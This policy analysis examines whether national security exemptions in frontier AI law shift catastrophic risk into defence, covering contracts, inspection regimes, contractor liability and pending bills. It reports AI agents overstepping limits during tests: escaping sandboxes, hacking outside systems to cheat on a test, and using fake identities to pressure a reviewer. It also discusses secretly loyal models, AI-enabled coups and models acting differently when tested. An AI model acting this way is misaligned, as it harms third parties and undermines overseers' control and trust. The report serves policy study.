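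The weapons clause depends heavily on rules that the Pentagon writes. If the Pentagon loosened its policy on human control, the contract might permit uses of AI in weapons that it now rules out. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to the rules in force when they signed it. That would help if a court agreed with this reading and if outsiders could find out about a breach.

In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater". He was criticising a direct rival on the day it won the business, so his opinion isn't neutral. OpenAI's filters could restrain a user more than Anthropic's contract did, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its two restrictions. But filters that block requests could also lead the Pentagon to make the same complaint about reliability that it made about Claude.

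Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

### Can a supplier's limits stand in for law?

A supplier can sometimes restrict a use that the law allows, but the Anthropic dispute suggests that such restrictions work only while the customer tolerates them. The two restrictions were in place for more than a year without the Pentagon calling them a security risk. Once the Pentagon objected, it could turn to competitors with looser terms. The White House has since strengthened its position with the supplier rules in NSPM-11.

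The two restrictions also covered little of what safety laws define as catastrophic risk. Neither addressed biological weapons or loss of control over a model, and Anthropic had already agreed to allow offensive cyber operations. A company decides for itself which dangers matter, and it can change its mind without a vote or public consultation, as OpenAI and Google did.

Congress could pass a statute setting limits for every supplier, which would answer the objection that a private company is making policy. The limits would outlast any single contract, though someone would still have to check whether they were followed on classified networks. A July report by the Congressional Research Service set out several ways for lawmakers to respond to the dispute, according to MeriTalk.

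Suppliers have even less control over models that anyone can download. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted an early version of Llama for intelligence work. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce this.

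## Would exemptions for frontier AI move catastrophic risk toward defence?

Exemptions for frontier AI will probably leave military uses under weaker rules, but they are unlikely to move much civilian work into defence while civilian rules are as light as they are now. That could change if governments began licensing frontier models and exempted their own projects. The answer also depends on the type of danger, because a defence programme may protect a model from theft better than a company does but be slower to tell anyone when the model does something alarming.

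The argument that exemptions will move catastrophic risk toward defence rests on four premises:

1. Defence programmes will train, modify or run frontier models.
2. Civilian rules reduce catastrophic risk.
3. Safeguards in defence are weaker.
4. Lighter rules draw work into defence.

If lighter rules don't draw work in, an exemption can still shelter dangerous work that defence agencies would have done anyway.

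### Will defence programmes build and run frontier models?

They already run and modify them, but no government seems to have trained a frontier model of its own.

Governments could still take over more of frontier AI development. *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) argues that advanced AI now counts as a strategic national asset rather than ordinary commercial software. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes several ways that very few organisations could end up controlling frontier AI. Development costs could rise beyond what most companies can pay, a government could centralise development, or one project could pull far ahead by using AI to speed up its own research.

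The law could also make AI research secret. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine a scheme that would let US agencies classify AI research, even when it is done outside government, as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear research. They favour the idea because it could keep dangerous methods from malicious actors. But they think courts would probably treat it as a prior restraint (a ban on speech before it occurs) and allow it only if the government could show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

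Classifying research would make it much harder for outsiders to find out whether anyone was following a safety law, though it wouldn't by itself exempt the research from that law.

### Do civilian rules reduce catastrophic risk?

SB 53 and the EU's power to fine developers are both recent, and nobody has measured how much effect they have. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that governments had largely not built dedicated systems for reviewing AI's safety like those they have for drugs and cars.

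Developers that sell to civilians have had some alarming accidents. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment, got onto the internet and hacked into another company's systems to cheat on a cybersecurity test. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, called this the first publicly known incident of its kind.

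Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests built by one outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the tests were misconfigured and it was online. Anthropic missed one of the four cases when it first searched about 141,000 transcripts. It later searched roughly 481 million and found nothing else as serious.

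These accidents suggest that civilian rules still leave most of the risk in place. If so, an exemption from them reduces safety less than an exemption from a strict law would. The rules may still be useful, because accidents are reported partly to prevent later ones.

### Are safeguards in defence weaker?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) make the most direct argument that talk of an arms race with China has lowered the standard of safety people accept for military AI. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry.

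Their argument starts with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the study of technological risk. Starr thought society should decide how much harm to tolerate from a technology, and engineers should then measure whether it stayed below that limit. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks of everyday life, and a far lower target for designers. He proposed these limits during an arms race with the Soviet Union, so rivalry didn't force engineers to abandon them.

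Safety engineers turn these limits into failure rates. On one common scale, a safety system with the highest rating may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed, while one with the lowest rating may fail up to once in ten.

Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI developers have no equivalent limits and have given older safety terms looser meanings. A "safety case", for example, used to mean a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system was safe enough for one use in one setting. Developers now apply the term to general claims, such as that a model won't cause a large-scale catastrophe, without saying what probability of catastrophe they would accept. They also test broad capabilities, which provides little evidence about a specific military use. Aviation regulators, by contrast, certify a particular aircraft design for particular conditions.

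Officials may then approve a system that only appears to meet military standards. Khlaaf and Myers West point to Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to work out how to evaluate models like those behind chatbots. It adopted the developers' approach of testing general capabilities, and its work ended with a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation".

Their account of the pressure on defence standards is convincing, and Hegseth's remark about "imperfect alignment" fits it well. But their account doesn't show that defence is less safe than the civilian sector. Their main targets include the safety frameworks that companies write for themselves, which SB 53 and the EU's code of practice both rely on. If their criticism is right, both sectors use the same weak methods, and the consequences are worse in war.

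Their argument also implies that the older defence standards were demanding. An agency that applied them properly to a frontier model might refuse to use it for many jobs that a civilian regulator would allow.

In 2025 Khlaaf and Myers West dismissed much of the concern about models acting autonomously as speculative. That part of their paper now holds up poorly, because several models have since attacked real systems without anyone telling them to.

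Defence also arguably has better security and testing, because it has classified networks and runs realistic weapons trials. State evaluators can use information that companies can't see. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, has argued that state bodies have "unique capability and expertise" for assessing national security risks. AISI works with Britain's cyber security centre and defence science laboratory, among others.

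So this premise is true of some safeguards, such as outside scrutiny, and probably false of others, such as protection against theft.

### A government test that caused an incident

AISI had good access to experts but still caused an incident of its own. In July 2026 it was testing how well seven AI models could solve a hacking challenge on simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says it ran the challenge 122 times, with internet access and with the developers' cyber safeguards turned off, to measure the models' maximum capabilities.

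In 10 of the runs, AI agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and an OpenAI model took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that this had depended on human vigilance.

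The agents were trying to finish the task, and nobody had told them to deceive anyone. Mistakes in some of the instructions made the challenge look impossible by the permitted route, though agents also misbehaved in some runs without those mistakes. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. AISI admitted that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and hadn't reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

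*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, though less often.

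This incident suggests that government testing can create the danger it is meant to study. It doesn't show that defence agencies are unusually careless, because AISI belongs to a civilian department and companies have had similar accidents. Defence programmes have the same reasons as AISI to remove a model's safeguards, and for offensive hacking they also need to connect the model to the outside world.

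A secret programme seems less likely to have responded as AISI did. AISI published its report on 4 August, a week after finding the problem, and informed the people affected. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of them around the start of October, after adding live monitoring and tighter internet controls, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Other testers could learn from this. A classified programme might fix its own systems just as well, but its staff might not be allowed to warn anyone else.

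### Would lighter rules draw work into defence?

At present, exemptions probably wouldn't move much catastrophic risk toward defence, because developers want to sell their models to a huge civilian market, where the civilian rules apply anyway. An exemption is useful to a company mainly for work it never intends to sell, such as experiments on models without safeguards.

The rules are also too light to be worth avoiding by moving into defence work. SB 53's penalties are small for a large developer, and writing safety reports costs very little compared with training a frontier model. Defence contracts bring other burdens, including secrecy, security clearances and a customer that may object to the supplier's terms.

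This objection is strong today but depends on the law staying as it is. Mark and Scher describe a much stricter system, approval regulation, in which a developer would need the government's permission to train a model, release it for download or offer it online. They compare this to the licensing of aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors. A company waiting for a licence would have a good reason to accept a defence contract that let it avoid the wait. The reactor start-ups did much the same when the Energy Department offered them a way around the civilian regulator.

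Rivalry between states may matter more than either kind of rule. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments don't know how much AI weapons will change warfare, so they may overestimate the effect to avoid investing too little, which leads their rivals to invest more. Davidson and colleagues also expect competition to push armed forces to automate.

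If they are right, military AI will grow regardless of civilian law, which is a good reason to doubt that exemptions cause the growth. But this does little to justify the exemptions, because more military AI means more activity under whatever weak rules apply there.

### How much relocation would cancel a rule's benefit?

A simple model can show when a safety rule would backfire by pushing work into defence. Let the risk from civilian frontier AI before the rule be 1. The rule cuts the risk of work that stays civilian by a fraction r. It also moves a share s of the work, measured by risk, to defence, where that work is m times as risky as it was before.

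The work that stays has a risk of (1 − s)(1 − r), and the work that moves has a risk of sm. The new total is therefore:

(1 − s)(1 − r) + sm

The rule has reduced total risk if this is below 1, which is the case when s(m + r − 1) is less than r. If r is 0.5 and m is 2, the rule increases total risk once more than a third of the work moves, as in the earlier example.

The table shows the share that would have to move to cancel the whole benefit, for other invented values.

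| Cut in civilian risk | Moved work is 1.5 times as risky | Twice as risky | 5 times as risky | 10 times as risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 11% | 5% |
| 80% | 62% | 44% | 17% | 8% |

When m is at most 1 − r, work in defence is at least as safe as it would have been under the civilian rule, so relocation doesn't reduce the rule's benefit. When m is between 1 − r and 1, relocation reduces the benefit but can't raise total risk above its level before the rule.

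In the table, a rule that cuts risk by only 10% loses its whole benefit if 9% of the work moves to defence and becomes twice as risky. But a rule that weak also gives companies little reason to move. A strict rule can still reduce total risk when more work moves, but it is likely to cause more of that movement. Nobody knows how quickly the share of work that moves (s) would rise with the rule's risk reduction (r), so we can't use the model to predict whether a particular law would backfire.

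The result changes if rivalry between states would have moved the work anyway. The rule should then be compared with a world where the same work moves but there is no rule, and total risk is (1 − s) + sm. The rule lowers that total by r(1 − s), which is a reduction unless every project moves. With a third of the work moving and its risk doubling, total risk would be about 1.33 without the rule and 1 with it. Someone who compared risk before and after the rule would see no improvement, even though the rule had prevented a quarter of the risk that would otherwise exist.

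AI also differs from a factory because a company can copy a model. A developer that adapts its model for an army usually keeps selling the original, so the military version adds risk without removing any from the civilian side. The rule causes this added risk only when the military version wouldn't have existed without it.

### Loss of control, misuse and theft

**Loss of control** can begin while a company is training or testing a model, and civilian rules mostly cover that stage. They cover much less of what happens when an agency modifies the model and uses it in secret. A hacking agent with internet access and no safeguards would work in conditions close to those of the AISI incident, against targets its operators had chosen to attack.

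Secrecy probably raises m here, because fewer outsiders would notice a problem. An isolated network could lower it if the agent could do its job without a connection. Military exercises might not settle which effect was larger. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that a model's invalid justifications could make monitoring harder, and they advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour just because the model seemed to think it was in a simulation. If an army dismissed such behaviour in an exercise, it could miss its best warning of a problem.

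**Misuse** by the general public is less likely in defence, where far fewer people can use a model and the government has vetted most of them. But vetting can miss a dangerous insider. If the FBI was right about who sent the 2001 anthrax letters, he had the necessary clearances. A model without the usual refusals could give a similar person expert help, and the supplier might not be able to see the prompts. For misuse as a whole, m could be above or below 1, depending on how many staff have access and whether anyone checks their prompts.

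The agency itself could also do great harm with a model, and SB 53 leaves out that risk if the use is lawful.

Moving to defence looks most helpful for reducing the risk of theft. Suppose a civilian rule halves the chance of theft, while a classified facility cuts it by three-quarters. Each model that moves is then less likely to be stolen than if it had stayed.

That holds only if the company doesn't keep a copy of the model. If it does, thieves can still target the company, and the military copy gives them a second target. Khlaaf and Myers West add that armed forces can inherit weaknesses from commercial suppliers when the commercial and military versions of a model aren't properly separate. An attacker who tampered with the original could affect the military version without entering a classified network. A state project that trained its own model and kept the only copy would avoid much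 of this risk, which is one of the better arguments for such a project.

### Accidents in weapons and cyber operations

The defence sector had weapons long before AI, so accidents could happen there even if exemptions shifted very little activity into it. But civilian companies supply many of the models, and a model that works well in an office can fail badly in a war.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues, who include a researcher at the US Army War College, describe AI as brittle, meaning that its performance can fall sharply in conditions unlike those it was trained in. For example, a targeting model trained in forests might misidentify vehicles in a desert. Testing can make this worse, because if developers keep adjusting a weapon until it does well on a European test range, it may become less able to cope with tropical conditions.

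An accident could also start or widen a conflict. A system guarding a tense border might mistake warning shots for an attack and return fire, or recommend that soldiers do so. Planning software can have similar effects without controlling a weapon, because commanders may trust its advice too much.

Errors can also build up when one AI system feeds another. Khlaaf and Myers West cite reporting on an Israeli algorithm that estimated how many civilians were in an area from nearby mobile phone signals. It didn't account for phones that were switched off or children without phones. A commander who combined that estimate with a wrongly identified target could badly misjudge an attack, even if each system's error rate looked tolerable on its own.

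Simmons-Edler and colleagues say that no binding standards govern how armed forces design, test or deploy AI. This is roughly true internationally, but the United States has a directive on autonomous weapons that binds the Pentagon's own staff. The directive doesn't cover autonomous cyber operations, which could spread damage far beyond their targets.

Most such accidents would kill too few people to count as a catastrophe under SB 53. The main exceptions are an accident that starts a war between major powers and a cyberattack that gets out of control.

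Civilian rules can still help indirectly. If they made the original model more reliable, the army would get a better product. Military safety standards can also affect civilian industries, which sometimes copy them. Khlaaf and Myers West worry that low standards for military AI could later become normal in policing or energy.

### Seizure of power

A small group could also use AI to take control of a country. Davidson and colleagues analyse this risk for AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. They estimate that by 2030 a leading company could run between a million and 10 billion copies of a system that matched human thinking, if the system used computing power as efficiently as the brain.

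Even a dictator currently needs soldiers and officials who will follow orders, and some of them may refuse. AI could remove this check in three ways:

- **Open loyalty to a leader.** An army might replace soldiers with robots that it had trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which came first.
- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company could have its models built to serve them covertly. Those models could then pass the loyalty on to later ones, including models that the army eventually bought.
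- **Exclusive access.** A few officials or executives could keep the most capable AI for themselves, citing security, and use it to plan a takeover.

A national security exemption makes some parts of a coup easier. It keeps outsiders away from the models that would matter most, and an emergency gives leaders an excuse to deploy them quickly. A single state-led project would add to the danger by putting the most capable models under one chain of command. Davidson and colleagues advise governments not to centralise AI development unless they need to in order to reduce other risks.

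Leaving AI with companies may not be safer. Davidson and colleagues think that leaders of AI projects are the people most likely to give AI systems secret loyalties. An elected government at least answers to courts and a legislature. Several companies and a government that can check one another are probably safer than either a dominant company or a dominant state project.

Current civilian rules hardly address coups, so r is close to zero for this risk. If m were above 1, almost any relocation would increase that risk in the model. A law that reduced the risk of engineered pathogens could therefore increase the risk of a coup if it drove frontier research into a project controlled by a few officials.

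The Pentagon's "any lawful use" terms don't permit a coup, since a coup is unlawful. But Davidson and colleagues want developers to write rules against helping with coups into their government contracts and their models. A supplier that can't restrict or observe how the government uses its model would struggle to enforce such rules.

### Which effect is likeliest for each risk?

| Risk | Likeliest effect | Confidence |
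|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Sheltering, mainly of government-only versions and secret tests | Moderate |
| Misuse | Residual concentration, if civilian safeguards improve while defence versions go without them | Low to moderate |
| Theft | Residual concentration, but probably slight, since company copies remain easier to steal | Low |
| Accidents in weapons or cyber operations | Sheltering | Fairly high |
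| Seizure of power | Stretching, if leaders use a defence exemption to control politics at home | Low |

The judgment about weapons is the most secure because it doesn't depend on a forecast. Armed forces already have these systems, and civilian AI laws already exclude them. The judgment about coups is the least secure because no one has carried out an AI-enabled coup, and the analysis assumes that institutions will use very capable AI and could still adopt safeguards. Stretching the exemption seems more likely than the other effects because a coup depends on controlling domestic police, officials and communications, and leaders could call AI used for any of these a national security tool.

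Relocation could do the most damage if it involved one very dangerous project, though it isn't the most likely effect for any of the five. A licensing law that exempted defence would make relocation considerably more likely, especially if the government then invited developers to do their riskiest research under contract.

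## Which ways of narrowing an exemption have worked?

The exem
ption limits with the best record let outsiders check secret work but restrict how much of it they see. Chemical weapons inspectors have worked at military sites under such restrictions since 1997, although Syria hid part of its programme from them for more than a decade. The proposals for military AI that have got furthest in Congress are weaker, because they mostly have the Pentagon check itself and report to lawmakers.

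### Six designs compared

| Design | Example | What it achieved | Cost in secrecy or speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waivers that expire and must be reported | US pollution laws | Presidents rarely used them before 2025, but renewed the Groom Lake waiver in almost the same words | Repeated paperwork, little lost secrecy |
| Removing immunity from fines | Federal hazardous waste sites since 1992 | States could punish past violations, though nobody has isolated the effect on pollution | Almost none in secrecy, some money |
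| Safety board with cleared staff | US nuclear weapons plants | Got dangerous materials cleaned up, sometimes a decade after the warning | Little, because the board cannot stop work |
| Inspectors with limited access | Chemical Weapons Convention | Verified the destruction of every declared stockpile but missed undeclared work | Disruption at the site and some risk of exposing secrets |
| Judicial review | Surveillance in Europe, Navy sonar in California | Forced changes where judges could rule without secret evidence | Years of delay |
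| Equal standards applied internally | British military aviation | A separate regulator, created after a fatal accident | Little, but the ministry still supervises itself |

Courts are best at narrowing an exemption when they can decide the case by interpreting a published rule. European judges could decide whether bulk data orders were lawful without learning whom the agencies were watching, while the Groom Lake workers needed evidence that the government could withhold. A lawsuit can change what the military does even if the military wins. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted two restrictions on Navy sonar exercises off California, deferring to the Navy's view of its training needs. The other four restrictions stayed in place because the Navy had not challenged them.

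Where the law exempts Britain's Ministry of Defence, the ministry's policy is to get results at least as good as the law requires, as far as reasonably practicable. Someone still has to check that it meets that standard. In 2006 a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. An independent review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, partly because the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe. In 2010 the ministry then set up the Military Aviation Authority, which is separate from the people who buy and fly its aircraft.

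### How chemical weapons inspectors enter military sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans its 193 members from making, holding or using chemical weapons. Like the Biological Weapons Convention, it judges many substances by their purpose and allows defensive work. But it also has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and sets quantity limits that inspectors can check. A member may hold at most one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals, such as sarin, for all permitted purposes combined. Inspectors visit the small facilities that make these chemicals for work like testing gas masks.

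The Chemical Weapons Convention does not exempt militaries. Inspectors monitored destruction at American and Russian military depots, and in July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents that members had declared.

If one member suspects another of hiding something, it can ask for a challenge inspection:

1. The accusing government names the site and explains its concern. The OPCW's Executive Council can block the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours.
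2. The accused government gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. It can negotiate over the site's perimeter, but must let inspectors inside within 108 hours of their arrival.
3. Staff at the site can then use "managed access". They may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. They may limit chemical tests to whether a listed chemical is present, or ask inspectors to choose a sample of buildings.
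4. If staff keep something from the inspectors, the government must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is not breaking the treaty.

Managed access lets a government protect a secret, but doesn't give the government a right to refuse inspection. The government must still satisfy the inspectors.

No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection. A government that asks for one risks embarrassment if inspectors find nothing, and may face a retaliatory request. The US Congress also weakened the procedure in 1998 by allowing the President to refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, an exception the treaty does not contain. There is good evidence that inspectors can work at declared military sites without exposing much, but managed access has never been used in a real inspection of a suspected cheat.

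### Syria and the law enforcement exception

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Despite the civil war, an international operation successfully removed them by June 2014, so nobody could use them again.

But the declaration was incomplete, and inspectors spent years asking questions that Syria did not answer properly. Syrian forces also kept attacking people with chlorine. The treaty bans chlorine as a weapon but doesn't limit ordinary stocks, because water companies and factories need it. In 2017 investigators from the UN and the OPCW concluded that the government had used sarin again, in Khan Shaykhun.

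Russia then vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate at the UN Security Council. OPCW members got around the veto in 2018 by voting to let the organisation identify attackers itself, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. Neither step gave inspectors full access, and their access began to improve only after President Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The OPCW then said that more than 100 sites might need checking, far more than Syria had declared.

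The convention also has an exception for law enforcement. Police may use tear gas, which armies may not use as a method of warfare. The treaty doesn't define law enforcement, so it was unclear whether the exception also covered stronger incapacitating drugs. In October 2002, Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic related to fentanyl into a Moscow theatre where Chechen militants were holding more than 800 people. About 130 hostages died, most of them from the gas. The members didn't settle the question until 2021, when they decided, by a vote that Russia opposed, that spraying such drugs is not a legitimate law enforcement purpose.

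### Drafting choices for frontier AI

A law could apply its duties to the model and its developer rather than to how the model is used. California could remove the exclusion for lawful federal activity from SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk and say instead that the law does not regulate how a federal agency lawfully uses a model. Whoever bought the model, its developer would still have to test whether it could help make a pathogen or evade control, and the state would stay out of military operations.

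The EU could similarly state that a company supplying a frontier model has the usual model duties even if its only customer is a defence ministry. The Court of Justice's surveillance rulings make duties on companies easier to defend than duties on the ministry. Neither change would cover a model that an agency trained itself. To cover such a model, a legislature with power over the agency would have to count the agency as a developer.

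The word "exclusively" in the EU's exclusion lets a supplier judge its own purpose. Legislators could replace that judgment with a certificate signed by a minister. Each certificate would name the model, the duties being lifted and the reason, and would lapse after a year or when the developer substantially changed the model. A judge or tribunal with security clearance could cancel it. Without that power, the certificate could become a formality, as the Groom Lake renewals did. In emergencies, the minister could sign first and send the certificate for review within 30 days.

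Incident reports could go to a cleared body outside the agency that uses the model. The nuclear safety board's troubles suggest that the statute should give this body a right to unredacted records and let it act when the President leaves seats empty. The body should also be able to warn other developers without revealing operational details. For example, it could tell them that a particular model disabled its own monitoring without saying which network the model was attacking.

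Loss-of-control testing should stay mandatory for defence models, and testers should examine the modified version that the agency will run. However, nobody yet has a good pass mark for these tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised one proposed federal framework for relying on loss-of-control metrics and certified assessors that did not yet exist. A law could start by requiring specified tests and a written judgement signed by a named official, and add pass marks later.

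Managed access could work for these tests. Examiners could question the model on an isolated machine without seeing the classified data used to train it, and compare a digital fingerprint of its files with that of the version in service. They could also pick a random sample of logged sessions for the agency to redact and hand over. But unlike a sample of sarin, a model may behave differently if it detects a test.

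### The government contractor defence

Lawsuits could give AI suppliers another reason to be careful, but US courts shield defence contractors from many of them. The main case is *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, drowned when his aircraft crashed off Virginia. His father argued that Boyle could not get out because the escape hatch opened outward, against the pressure of the water. A jury ordered the manufacturer to pay $725,000.

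The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that federal law can block such claims. A contractor escapes liability for a design defect in military equipment if:

1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications,
2. the equipment matched them, and
3. the contractor warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that federal law leaves it to the government to decide how to balance safety against combat performance when choosing a design for military equipment. He argued that if juries could hold contractors liable for the government's choice, contractors would refuse the work or raise their prices. Justice William Brennan objected in dissent that Congress had considered protecting contractors from such liability but had never done so.

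An ordinary commercial AI model fits the first condition poorly. Scalia gave the example of an official who orders stock helicopters by model number. Such an order doesn't show that the government cared which way the hatch opened, so the manufacturer would get no protection for the hatch. A supplier that removed particular safeguards at an agency's request would have a much better defence. The meaning of "reasonably precise specifications" is less clear for a model whose behaviour comes largely from training rather than from a design that an official could approve.

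The third condition is a bigger problem for safety because it covers only dangers that the contractor actually knew about, so a company that tests less has less to disclose. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* seems to refer to this gap when it warns that companies may escape liability for risks they should have anticipated. Under its proposal, defence contractors would have to disclose known risks, the limits of their testing and significant incidents. Companies could face civil liability and penalties if they knowingly hid serious risks, recklessly ignored warning signs or misrepresented their systems.

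Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, so a company that was merely careless might still escape liability. A simple addition would deny the *Boyle* defence to any supplier that skipped the mandatory tests. Suppliers would then gain legal protection by looking for dangers rather than by staying ignorant of them.

### Proposals in Congress

New rules are most likely to come through the defence bill, because Congress passes one every year. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version for fiscal 2027 (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026).

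The Senate committee's version would write the Pentagon's existing review of autonomous weapons into law, according to Arms Control Today. Operators would need a way to supervise and stop these systems, which would have to keep records of how they selected targets. It would bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. The Pentagon would also keep a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. But the Pentagon's operational test office would check performance, and the administration has asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

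Most of this concerns weapons rather than general-purpose models. One exception is a section of the committee's bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026), on "biosecurity procurement requirements" for certain AI models. It suggests that senators have at least noticed the risk that a model bought for defence could help someone make a pathogen.

The House version is looser. It gives the Pentagon a year to update its autonomous weapons policy and requires procedures for identifying the commanders responsible, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). *The NDAA* also identifies gaps in last year's defence act, which requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days when it waives its weapons policy. The notice must be unclassified and include the waiver's expected duration, but the Pentagon need not report an extension. The same act requires an assessment of major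 AI systems by January 2028, but it defines "major" as having at least 500 users a year, so a hacking model used by 40 specialists might never be assessed.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656), goes further than either version. A very senior Pentagon official would have to approve AI that supports lethal targeting or cyber operations outside the Pentagon's own networks, and could do so only after realistic testing and a legal review. Congress would normally be notified 15 days before the first deployment, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. The bill would also ban most autonomous weapons unless Congress approved a specific one, and each approval would expire after three years.

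Its incident rules come closest to covering catastrophic risk. Suppliers of frontier models would have 72 hours to report theft or tampering, and seven days to report dangerous behaviour that the Pentagon did not already know about, including deception, unauthorised autonomous action and new abilities related to biological weapons. The reports would go to the Pentagon, which would have a week to notify the armed services committees. Congress could then monitor incidents from outside the Pentagon, but no independent technical body would examine the reports.

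Gillibrand's bill, S. 4656, went to the Armed Services Committee on 2 June. Eight days later the committee finished a defence bill based mainly on a different proposal, from Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The defence bill left out Gillibrand's ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets. If Congress doesn't pass S. 4656 before early January, she will have to introduce it again.

Others have kept pushing for more. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* recommended that the final defence bill include strong safeguards for safety, ethics and the Pentagon's legal obligations. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* aims to improve tracking of AI security and safety incidents more generally.

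Newer bills on civilian AI could matter just as much. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three of them in early December. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. The revised FRONTIER Act would no longer override stronger state laws. If the evaluators had security clearances and could also test defence versions, the SAFE AI Act would come close to managed access.

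Congress also needs a way to enforce whatever it passes, since courts seldom hear disputes about reports an agency owes lawmakers. One option is to withhold money that officials care about. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, notes that the Senate's bill restricts some officials' travel until they meet set objectives.

### The military's objections

The Pentagon's main objection is delay. Developers release new models every few months, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared in a January memo that "speed wins", as Basumallik and colleagues noted. A review that took a year would leave troops with obsolete software. That is a good argument against approving every use separately, but a weaker one against testing each model once, because dozens of units could rely on the same result. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress let detailed rules on autonomous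 weapons expire after a year or two, so that it has to fix any that prove unworkable.

Secrecy is a harder problem for AI than it was for chemical plants, because a list of what a model can do may be valuable to an enemy. Clearances and managed access reduce the danger but don't remove it, since every extra person who knows a secret could leak it. But the Pentagon already accepts that risk from suppliers' cleared engineers, and a few examiners would add little to it.

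Commanders also argue that only they can weigh a technical danger against the danger of losing a battle. The nuclear safety board's design partly addresses this objection, because it leaves the decision with the Secretary but requires the Secretary to respond in writing to a warning. That balance seems reasonable for most military uses, but less so for a model that might escape its operators' control, because an escape would endanger many people whom the commander has no authority to put at risk.

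Another objection is that China will not accept the same limits. This is a serious argument against giving up a useful weapon unilaterally, but a much weaker one against testing for loss of control, because a model that ignores its operators is no use to the army that deployed it.

Finally, suppliers may say that liability would drive them out of defence work, which was part of Scalia's reasoning in *Boyle*. Congress offered another solution in a 1958 law, which lets the Pentagon agree to cover a contractor's losses from unusually hazardous work. Injured people can then still recover damages, and the government pays for a risk it chose to take.
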